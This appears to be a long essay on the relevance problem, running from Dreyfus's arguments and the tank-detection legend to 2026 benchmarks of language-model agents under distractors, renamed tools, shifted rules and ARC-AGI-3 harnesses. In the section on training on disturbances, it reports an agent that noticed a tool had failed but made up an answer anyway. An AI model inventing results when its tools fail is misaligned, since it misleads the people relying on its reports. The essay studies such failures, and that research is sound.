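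His example is a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces one batter with another, who hits a home run. The team's owner complains that the replacement has the lower batting average. The manager answers that the replacement does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that the replacement does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics would prolong the argument without settling which statistics matter.

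Chapman, who had helped program Pengi, and a colleague had proposed a way to learn relevance from statistics. Their system starts by assuming that no feature matters, then records how well things go when each feature is present or absent. It counts a feature as relevant if it seems to make a difference. Dreyfus thought the brain probably does something vaguely like this. But a feature may matter only in combination with others, or only in some situations, so the system would have to keep many more statistics. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations of all sizes. There is also no limit to the features that might matter in some situation, and Dreyfus knew of no way for a system to add new ones when its first set proved inadequate.

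Even if these problems were solved, someone would still have to specify the reward. The rules of backgammon settle who has won, but for ordinary life a programmer would need a rule that gives the immediate satisfaction from every possible action in every situation. Dreyfus argues that people need no such rule because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of what is appropriate. If these depend on having a vulnerable body and growing up in a culture, a learning machine would have to be much like a person to generalise as people do.

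The first part of this argument is sound. In the cows and camels example, the training photographs alone don't determine whether "same type" means the same animal or the same ground. The objection about statistics is weaker now, because it assumes a system needs a separate record for each combination of features. A transformer keeps no such records, but its attention weights can still make the importance of one word depend on the others. The last step is also questionable. A machine may well need a sense of similarity close to the human one, but it might acquire that from something other than a body and needs of its own.

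### The network that was supposed to detect tanks

Dreyfus illustrated his argument with a story that became one of the best-known in AI. He wrote that the army tried to train an early neural network to recognise tanks in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks, then photographed it on a later day with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learned to tell the two sets apart, even in photographs held back from training. The researchers then took more photographs in the same forest to check the result, and the network failed on them. Someone eventually noticed that the photographs without tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

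This probably never happened. The book presents the story as fact, but *Detecting Tanks* points out that Dreyfus and his brother called it a "legend" in a paper from the same year and gave no source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, could not trace any of them to a report of an actual experiment. The versions also contradict one another. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the misleading cue is clouds, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

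The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience. In an email that appears in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone explained how a network had learned to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, though he did not claim that anyone ever checked this.

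The essay suggests that the talk was about a tank detector for aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong. A report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, and Kanal later recalled that the system worked well enough for the army to classify the results. The secrecy would also have prevented anyone from correcting the rumour.

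A made-up example can illustrate a sound point, but it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs. Similar doubts apply to another popular example, a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

The essay cites a 2019 comparison in which an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse pictures. A neural network trained for the same task used the horses themselves, although it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection of images and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell sharply, from 57% to 36%, but it had clearly learned something about cars as well as something about the collection.

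### What broad human data can supply

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that shortcuts like the one in the story have become less likely. Image networks commonly train on a million or more pictures in a thousand categories, from many photographers and places. Measuring brightness might separate two categories, but it is of little use for separating a thousand. Even developers with only a few hundred pictures for their own task often start from a network trained this way, which already responds to edges and shapes. Developers also crop the pictures at random during training and randomly brighten or darken them, which makes brightness a poor cue.

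The argument seems even stronger for language models, which have to predict text by a vast number of writers on almost every subject. What people write also reflects what they find similar and think matters. A police report of an accident mentions the petrol on the road but not the shape of the clouds, so a model that learns to predict such reports learns something about which facts people pick out. The writers' sense of relevance came from the bodies and needs that Dreyfus thought necessary for it, but the model might learn it without having either.

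This is a good reply to the claim that a machine must resemble a person to generalise like one. It doesn't establish that the model picks up all of that sense, because people rarely write down what every reader takes for granted. Text also contains shortcuts. In school arithmetic, nearly every number in a problem is there because the solution needs it, so using all the numbers works much better for textbook exercises than for a shopkeeper reading through invoices. Training on narrower tasks after pretraining can introduce more shortcuts, since it rewards whatever scores well.

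### Irrelevant facts in text problems

Researchers can test for the arithmetic shortcut by adding a fact that the solution doesn't need. Suppose a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each, and 3 of the trays are slightly dented. There are 96 rolls, but a model that uses every number in the problem might subtract the dented trays and answer 72.

Models did poorly in early tests of whether they could ignore irrelevant information. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences to primary-school problems could substantially reduce accuracy, according to the survey of earlier work in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026). In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues included a harder version, GSM-NoOp, in their benchmark GSM-Symbolic, adding statements that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Developers have since replaced the models used in those experiments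 several times.

Some distractions are easier to ignore than others. *DAGGER* (2026) criticises the earlier practice of inserting unrelated sentences into problems, because a model can filter them out by topic alone. Its test instead adds facts about the same people, objects and events as the original problem. If the question is how many apples Rahim has, an added sentence might say how many apples his sister has. To ignore it, a model has to work out whose apples the question is about.

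*BanglaMATH* (2025) tested how distractions affect Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two models with the best results on its school mathematics problems in Bangla. Adding two details that were related to a problem but irrelevant to its solution lowered each model's accuracy by roughly 20%. In some cases, the added details alone changed the models' reasoning. Both models might have been less affected in English, which makes up far more of most models' training text.

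*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. The model paid much more attention to the added text when it got the answer wrong than when it got it right. This fits the idea that irrelevant text can draw attention away from relevant text, but it doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors. The model's attention might instead spread more widely when it is already failing to solve a hard problem.

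The best recent models do much better on at least one test. *DERELAB* (2026) gives a model new pieces of evidence one at a time, only some of which should affect its conclusion. In the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did so after 15.2%. Every other model stayed below 6%, including GPT-5.1 at 0.9% and Qwen3-32B at 0.2%.

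The models' confidence was less steady than their answers. In *DERELAB*, relevant updates shifted GPT-5.1's confidence only about 1.3 times as much as irrelevant ones. Every other model except Qwen3-32B reacted at least as strongly to irrelevant updates as to relevant ones in some part of the test. A model can therefore keep the right answer while still giving weight to irrelevant information, and a few more distractions might change the answer. *DERELAB* and *BanglaMATH* use different tasks and languages, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to progress alone.

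### The frame problem as a written puzzle

Shoko Oka, an independent researcher, tried to test models on the frame problem itself in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. Her prompt asks a model to act as a city guide and lists ten things going on in the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model must say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that there is construction on the way, the path near the café is closed, and the visitor now wants to take a train from the station to a museum after the library.

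Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models, with no examples of good answers. One of the 13 was a compressed version of another. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with up to 10 points for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information, adapting to changes and explaining the choice clearly. The average scores were:

| Model | Average out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
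| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |

The compressed Phi 3 averaged 19, and the six other small models averaged 10 or less. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to have a substantial ability to answer the problem.

The scoring gives reason for caution. ChatGPT-4o was one of the models tested, and no person marked the answers, although Oka numbered them to hide which model had written each one. She describes the answers from the two versions of Phi 3 as superficially identical, yet their scores differ by nine points. The prompt also doesn't say where the library is in relation to anything else, so no route can be checked against a map. The scores largely reflect another model's rating of how sensible the explanations sounded. Oka acknowledges that the scoring needs checking against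 human judgement and that a written scenario doesn't fully simulate a real task.

A well-marked version would still leave out most of the relevance problem, because Oka has already reduced the city to ten facts and told the model that it can ignore some of them. Reading all ten takes little time, and sorting them requires common sense about walking through a town, which training text contains plenty of.

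The second half of the puzzle comes closer, because the visitor's new plan changes what matters. The delayed trains matter little while the visitor is only walking to the library, but a great deal once they have to catch a train afterwards. However, the models had the whole prompt from the start, so they never had to notice that a fact they had dismissed had become important. The benchmark shows that the better models of early 2025 could sensibly sort a short list of facts they were given, whereas an agent in the city would have had to make the list itself.

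### Reading correctly and choosing badly

An agent that has all the relevant facts can still fail to act on them. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested a model's grasp of the facts separately from its choice of action. They took 19,663 moments from tasks such as household simulations, text games, customer service and coding, and asked the model to choose the next action from a list at each one. They also asked it factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The model answered each question without seeing its other answers.

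The study tested 17 fast systems, most of them built to pick an option in a single pass without writing out their reasoning, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 88% of the time, and the best fast system did so 81% of the time. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong choices came when the system had answered every factual question correctly.

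That result arises partly because GPT-6.1 rarely misread. It answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of cases, so about 94% of its errors would have followed correct reading even if reading had no effect on its choices. The actual figure was 85%, because it chose wrongly in about 10% of the cases it had read correctly and 30% of those it had misread. In the text game, 96% of the choices counted as errors after correct reading also turned out to be equally good moves.

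The factual questions might also have left out something the decision depended on, so Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 cases in which four facts settled the answer. Each case had a numbered list of rules and an instruction to apply the first one that fitted. For instance, one list might say to replace a parcel if it is lost, and otherwise to refund the customer if they paid twice. The record of events also established four facts that no rule mentioned, each suggesting a plausible but wrong action.

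JEV, a commercial system, identified the relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when it saw only a list of the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to work from the record of events. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the record raised this to 97%, while a summary of the irrelevant ones lowered it to 75%. Its mistakes were mainly skipping the first rule that fitted and applying a later one, or acting on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

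A system called Clef mostly made the second kind of mistake, and removing the irrelevant facts raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%. This resembles reliance on a shortcut cue, since a fact that often calls for action elsewhere seems to prompt it here too. The experiment doesn't show that training taught Clef this link. Not all the fast systems had this trouble. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99% of the time from the record alone.

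GPT-6.1, which reasoned before choosing, made a different kind of mistake from JEV. It chose correctly in 93% of these cases, and in most of its errors it had at least one of the four facts wrong. Most language-model agents now write out some reasoning before they act, so JEV's difficulty in putting facts together may be less common among them.

In the household simulation, giving the models more facts helped only a little. JEV chose the right action 72% of the time, and no list of correct facts raised this by more than 6 points. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or searching for one, raised it by 16 points. The sub-goal determines which facts matter, much as making tea or cleaning the cupboard did for the robot with the cup. When JEV had to name the sub-goal itself, it was right only two-thirds of the time. Extra facts could even lower accuracy. When one needed object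 had been located and another had not, a list of the places still to search cut Gemma's accuracy from 66% to 34%. Gemma searched when it should have fetched the object already located.

Two further tests changed what the right action was. In a cooking game, the text included a notice that the usual rules did not apply, and JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B followed the new rules at least 90% of the time. In the customer-service cases, Li and colleagues edited one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action. The same four systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the cases. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a loose comparison. Still, an accident on the road is more like the edited record, because there is no notice that the usual rules have stopped applying.

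Customer service was also where GPT-6.1 did worst relative to the others. When a customer had just confirmed a change and the next step was to make it, GPT-6.1 instead wrote back to the customer in 17% of cases and looked something up again in another 5%, both of which the benchmark counts as errors. Checking again before changing someone's booking is often a good habit, and GPT-6.1 was more accurate than four of the fast systems when a reply was the right next step.

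## Changing an agent's environment after training

In the customer-service cases with edited records, four systems read the new facts correctly but often acted as if nothing had changed. Other researchers have looked for similar failures by changing an agent's environment and measuring how far its score falls.

The size of the fall means little unless we know what sort of change caused it. A surface change alters how things look or what they are called, but not which features determine the right action. For example, a company makes a surface change if it renames its "refund" tool "repay" without changing how the tool works. The experiments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) include changes like this. Several reviewers check that each new name means the same as the old one and makes the task neither easier nor harder.

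A change in what matters makes a different feature decisive, or gives a familiar feature a different consequence. For example, the refund tool might keep its name while a new rule requires a manager to approve each refund before an agent uses the tool. An agent that could previously ignore managers now has to check for their approval. This kind of change is relevant to Wheeler's inter-context problem, while simply renaming the tool is not. An agent that fails when the tool is renamed has probably learned the wrong cue.

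### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used rewards to train two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They used five text environments: an online shop (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid of rooms with objects to find (BabyAI). They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five, including the four held-out environments, in which it had not trained. The table gives the change from the original model's score, in points out of 100.

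| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.32 | +41.5 | +3.44 |

The agents handled harder tasks in the same environment much better. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A harder shopping task is a new instance of a familiar kind of situation, since the agent still has to find a product that fits a description by searching and clicking.

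The small average changes in held-out environments combine large gains with large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. That skill is useful in both environments because each requires choosing good search terms and picking the useful parts out of long results.

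In 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and held-out environment, the score fell below the original model's. This is negative transfer, in which training for one task makes an agent worse at another. Ten of the 12 falls were in ALFWorld or SearchQA, although some were tiny. Xi and colleagues attribute the difficulty there to strict rules about valid actions and a lack of helpful feedback. ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens" after every invalid action. Both models improved in TextCraft and BabyAI after training in any of the other environments.

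The largest drop was in the 7B model's WebShop score, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Of the environments, only BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. According to Xi and colleagues, the agent came to depend on this list and then failed to use valid actions without it. If so, the list was a kind of shortcut cue. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after training with the same list, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

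One attempted remedy was to train an agent in several environments in turn, which worked well for those environments. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments in sequence did about as well as training on a mix of them. But the 20 two-stage runs brought little improvement in environments outside the sequence. Their scores imply an average gain of about 3.8 points in the three environments the agent had not trained in, compared with 3.44 after training in one. A developer with hundreds of environments, rather than two, might get broader transfer.

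These results fit the view that training improves an agent mostly within the contexts it covers. They are weaker evidence about the inter-context problem, because moving from BabyAI to WebShop changes the action names, the observation layout, the background knowledge needed and the goal at once. Any of these changes, including the superficial ones, could have caused the fall in performance.

### Renamed tools and new rules

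Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes, most of them one at a time. Their agent uses 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. One tool finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds a phone number from coordinates, and a third finds a name from a phone number, so some questions take several steps. The places have random names, so the agent cannot answer from memory.

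Researchers trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model on up to 6,050 examples, using either supervised training on example solutions or reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct answers. They then tested both agents on 880 questions about other places.

They call the setting OpenAgent. It covers shifts in the user's queries, in the available actions, in the observations that tools return, and in the domain, where all of these change together. The tests fall into four tiers by the ability they require: perception (understanding requests and tool descriptions), interaction (responding to feedback), reasoning (applying new rules and reordering steps) and internalization (recognising impossible tasks and carrying a method into another domain). The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each change. Where they altered several tools, the figure is an average over those tools.

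| What changed | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Label for a tool's inputs | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Format of a tool's results | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Tool name replaced with a synonym | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool name replaced with a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Questions about places turned into medical ones | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Irrelevant text added to the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
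| Discount that a price tool applies | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Tool breaks and names its replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tool returns nothing, without explanation | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Familiar tool given a different purpose | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Order of the look-ups reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Most surface changes barely affected the reinforcement-trained agent. The supervised agent lost 17 points when a tool's name became a code such as "Tool_a2fb", although the description still explained what the tool did. It had evidently learned to choose tools largely by name. The switch to medical questions is also a surface change, though a large one, because each medical tool corresponds to one of the original tools and the steps are the same.

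The new discount changes only the factor. The agent still has to read it in the tool's description and divide by it, so what matters is the same. Reinforcement training dealt with this change completely. In one case the supervised agent wrote that it was dividing 18.8 by the new factor, 0.1, but gave the answer as 94, which is the result of dividing by 0.2, a factor from its training. It put the correct figure, 188, in brackets.

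The last two rows of the table show changes in what matters. When the tool for adult ticket prices starts calculating only service fees, its familiar name becomes misleading and the agent must follow the description instead. When the look-ups run in the opposite order, the same question requires a different first step. Both agents lost more than half their accuracy when the order was reversed. They often assumed the old order even though the tool descriptions gave the new one.

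The exact figures for the reversed order are unreliable, because the supervised agent scored 15.1% after 600 training steps and 39.7% after 800, even though its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The original model, before either kind of training, scored 20.2%, so supervised training had lowered the score at 600 steps but raised it at 800.

The reinforcement-trained agent also adapted better when the environment signalled a change clearly. It answered 89% of the questions correctly when a broken tool returned a message naming its replacement, but 63% when the tool returned nothing, although another tool could still do the job. Lv and colleagues suggest that supervised agents ignore such feedback because every result in their training examples confirmed the previous step, whereas an agent that ignores an error during reinforcement training loses reward.

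That account doesn't explain why irrelevant text harmed the reinforcement-trained agent more. When Lv and colleagues buried the request in friendly chatter, that agent lost 30 points, while the supervised agent lost seven. Ignoring chatter is one of the simplest parts of the relevance problem, so we can't conclude that reinforcement training makes an agent generally better at finding what matters.

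Failures in these tests are better evidence about the inter-context problem than successes are, because the agent's context window included a description of nearly every change. An agent that mishandles a new rule it has been given is unlikely to do better with one it has to discover. Success means only that the agent coped with a change that someone else noticed and described.

### Training on disturbances

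Lv and colleagues also tested a remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which adds disturbed examples to supervised training. These make up 30% of the data by default. In some, a tool returns an unexpected message and the example then shows a suitable correction. In others, a tool fails with no alternative and the right response is to decline. The rest have reworded tool names and descriptions.

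The remedy had a large effect in the chosen tests. When a familiar tool had a new purpose, an agent given ordinary supervised training lost 50.4% of its usual accuracy in the reported case. Training with disturbed examples cut the loss to 4.1%. When a necessary tool had failed and no other could replace it, the disturbed examples raised the rate at which the supervised agent declined to answer from 0.2% to 99.6%.

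Recovery from the reversed order is less certain. Lv and colleagues report that the remedy reduced the relative loss from 28.0% to 9.8%, but the original loss is 52% in their detailed results. The 28.0% matches the loss they found with medical questions, so the improvement was probably on those questions. Their summary and detailed results also differ on the loss when a tool names its replacement.

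Lv and colleagues also tried each type of disturbance separately. Examples of fatal errors raised the refusal rate on impossible tasks to 99.2% but did little for the other problems. Unexpected messages helped the agent respond to feedback, but it still refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Rewording helped mostly with misleading names and with what the summary calls reasoning. Each type of example mainly fixed the failure it resembled, although they generated the examples without using the variations in the tests.

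This is useful for engineers, who can often predict that tools will break or be renamed. It does less to solve the inter-context problem, because the designers had to think of each type of disturbance in advance. The stereotype-based programs that Dennett criticised had the same limitation.

Refusal illustrates the difficulty. The reinforcement-trained agent often recognised that a tool was unavailable but invented an answer anyway. In one case it wrote that the distance tool wasn't working, then proposed assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres. Every task in its training had a solution, so it never received a reward for declining, and nothing in its training had made an unavailable tool a reason to stop.

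### A game with hidden and shifting rules

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), agents played a game and had to discover some of its rules. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a square grid and leave through a door. It normally sees only the 25 squares around it, so much of the map is hidden, but it can use energy to see further or to reveal unknown squares.

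The game is also noisy, so some squares appear incorrectly and some moves fail. Conditions change every 25 steps, hazards spread, and the player jumps to another place every 50 steps. After 100 steps the agent's own abilities change. For example, moving may become less reliable, or looking may use more resources.

Some squares follow a rule that isn't in the game's instructions. If the player has plenty of energy, interacting with the square produces a key half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the square, the square becomes another hazard. This is closer to the inter-context problem than a rewritten tool description is, because the agent has to find out for itself which feature matters, in this case energy.

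Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games for each model and grid size. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 games, chance could easily move a score by 10 points, so the order of the top models means little. The results also lack a comparison with the same games played without disturbances, so a model that wins half its games might be adapting poorly, or the game might be hard. The default map contains only two of the three keys, and the third must come from a square whose contents depend partly on luck, so even a perfect player would probably lose some games.

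Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute failures to models committing early to a hypothesis about the hidden rules, gathering too little or too much information, and not readjusting after conditions change. The record of actions partly supports this. The stronger models did most of their extra looking in the first few steps and then nearly stopped, although conditions kept changing. But a player who has seen most of a small map has less reason to look again, and a count of actions doesn't show which hypothesis a model was using.

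The evidence is clearer for Qwen3, which spent many of its early steps interacting with nearby squares and used up most of its energy. This made the undisclosed rule less likely to produce a key. The version tested does not reason before it answers, so comparing it with the other models is not quite fair. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps gathering information than the other strong models did, and its wins were the shortest on average, but the games it won may have been the easier ones.

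Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested each change on its own, with the others switched off. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another place every 10 steps, and moderate noise seemed to help both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest that disruption can help a model explore. But they played only five games at each setting, so one lucky win raises the score by 20 points. These tests can't establish which kind of change the models handle worst.

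### Whether stronger models do better

The grid game tested some of the leading models available at the start of 2026, but the two training studies used Qwen2.5, a family of models from September 2024. One reasonable objection is that a 7B model is small, and that months of training on varied tasks might prevent the narrow habits produced by a few hundred steps in one environment. Nobody appears to have published results from the same three sets of tests on later frontier models, so related experiments on stronger models have to be used instead.

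The objection is largely right about surface changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers handle changes to their environment almost perfectly on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that under cosmetic changes to the computer environment, the Claude agent's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, GPT-5's fell from 57.6% to 56.1%, and Kimi's rose slightly. Consistency fell more, with the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three attempts dropping from 61.2% to 55.7%.

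Strong models still have some trouble with surface changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that most frontier models handled reworded instructions on τ-bench, but rewording clearly lowered several models' performance on GAIA, which has more open-ended questions. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that new layouts or characters could slow an agent's learning even when the rules stayed the same.

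Engineers can often repair this sort of failure without retraining. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed inputs, out-of-date examples and distracting extra tools. In its main results, an automatic check of the agent's tool calls could detect 65 of the 67 errors these changes caused. Such a check can catch a refund request that uses an old label, but it would miss a correctly written request that no manager had approved, unless someone had already added a test for approval.

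There is much less evidence about changes in what matters, and it is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes that its tests do not yet include new versions of a tool's interface or reorganised data. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), removing a tool or adding a fake one each lowered the score of one recent model, Hunyuan-3-High, by about five points, and replacing a tool's description lowered it by more. This suggests that the model relied on descriptions, unlike the supervised agent that chose tools by name. The result is tentative because it comes from 67 altered versions of only 25 tasks.

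In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of tools that could do the same job, then silently changed which group was reliable in the middle of a session. A control session without the change isolated its effect. Weaker models often didn't use the reliable group at all. Frontier models kept using it, but alongside the other groups. Using every group protects an agent when an extra attempt does no harm, but it would be a poor policy for refunds or deletions. Ye concludes that agents are brittle when they can observe a change only indirectly.

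*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and acted in a simple grid world based on the model's existing expectations. The agent was competent when the world mostly matched those expectations, but its success rate fell almost to zero when one hidden rule contradicted them.

Even success on such tests would be hard to interpret for the largest models, because outsiders can't check whether their training included many similar situations.

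## Learning an unfamiliar environment while acting

When nobody has described the rules of an environment, an agent has to discover them by acting. Suppose a game shows a blue square, a red block and a row of ten white marks, with no instructions. An agent could learn to play it in five steps:

1. Explore. It presses a key. The blue square moves right and one white mark disappears.
2. Record. It notes both changes.
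3. Form a hypothesis. It supposes that the marks count the remaining moves and that the red block is the goal.
4. Test. It predicts that the level will end when the square reaches the block, and moves the square there.
5. Revise. The level continues, but the square has turned red. The agent now supposes that the block works like a pot of paint, and looks for something that only a red square can open.

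A language-model agent has to do this through in-context learning.

Each step can fail. An agent that keeps pressing one key never learns what the others do. If it notices the movement but not the missing mark, it will run out of moves without knowing why. Its observations also fit more than one hypothesis. A mark might disappear with every move, or with every key press, including presses that push the square against a wall. Moving right again is a poor test because both hypotheses predict that a mark will disappear. If the agent starts with even odds and the result has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, the odds stay even. Pushing against the wall is a better test because the hypotheses predict different results. If the result has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the odds become 9 to 1. Even then, the agent may explain the result away or revise the wrong belief.

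Some researchers write these steps into the agent's instructions. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026) tells an agent to state what it expects to see before each move, then to state every visible change, expected or not. The agent keeps its understanding of the game in a file that it can revise. Noting unexpected changes helps because an agent that looks only for what it predicted could miss the disappearing mark. Listing every change is practical on a small screen where little changes at once, but an agent that tried to do so at the scene of an accident would run out of time to act, as R2D1 did.

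### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that require all five steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, built the games and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most five keys and an undo button, and can also select a cell. Nothing changes until they act. Players are told neither the rules nor the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

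With 4,096 cells to select, a player could have 4,102 possible actions in one turn and nearly 17 million sequences of two. A computer could still try a great many of them. An early version of the benchmark had six games and, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains, allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game. It ranked agents by the levels they completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. The full version stops an agent once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. It also makes efficiency part of the score. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that learn such games by writing programs, gives the formula, in which each level contributes

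level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an agent completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions, its score for the game is

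(1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15 = 10%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels, so humans can solve every game, though not everyone can. The baseline also comes from people who completed the level, so a typical player scores well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

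Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Its score was 0.50% after the foundation rescored the results in April. If each of the test's 55 games had five levels, an agent could earn that score by completing only the first level of about four games as efficiently as the human baseline.

### What the agent keeps from one move to the next

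Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's Standard harness. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
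|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries only the notes it selects into the next turn. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

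OpenAI had examined the same issue in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model did surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise older material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

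Sol had therefore often failed to record what it would need later. A player who moves a square towards a wall to test an idea learns little from the result if they have forgotten the idea by the next turn. With the Provider Adapter, Astra can also put off some decisions about what is relevant, because its earlier reasoning remains available even if it didn't write a note. The low score in the Standard column is odd, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

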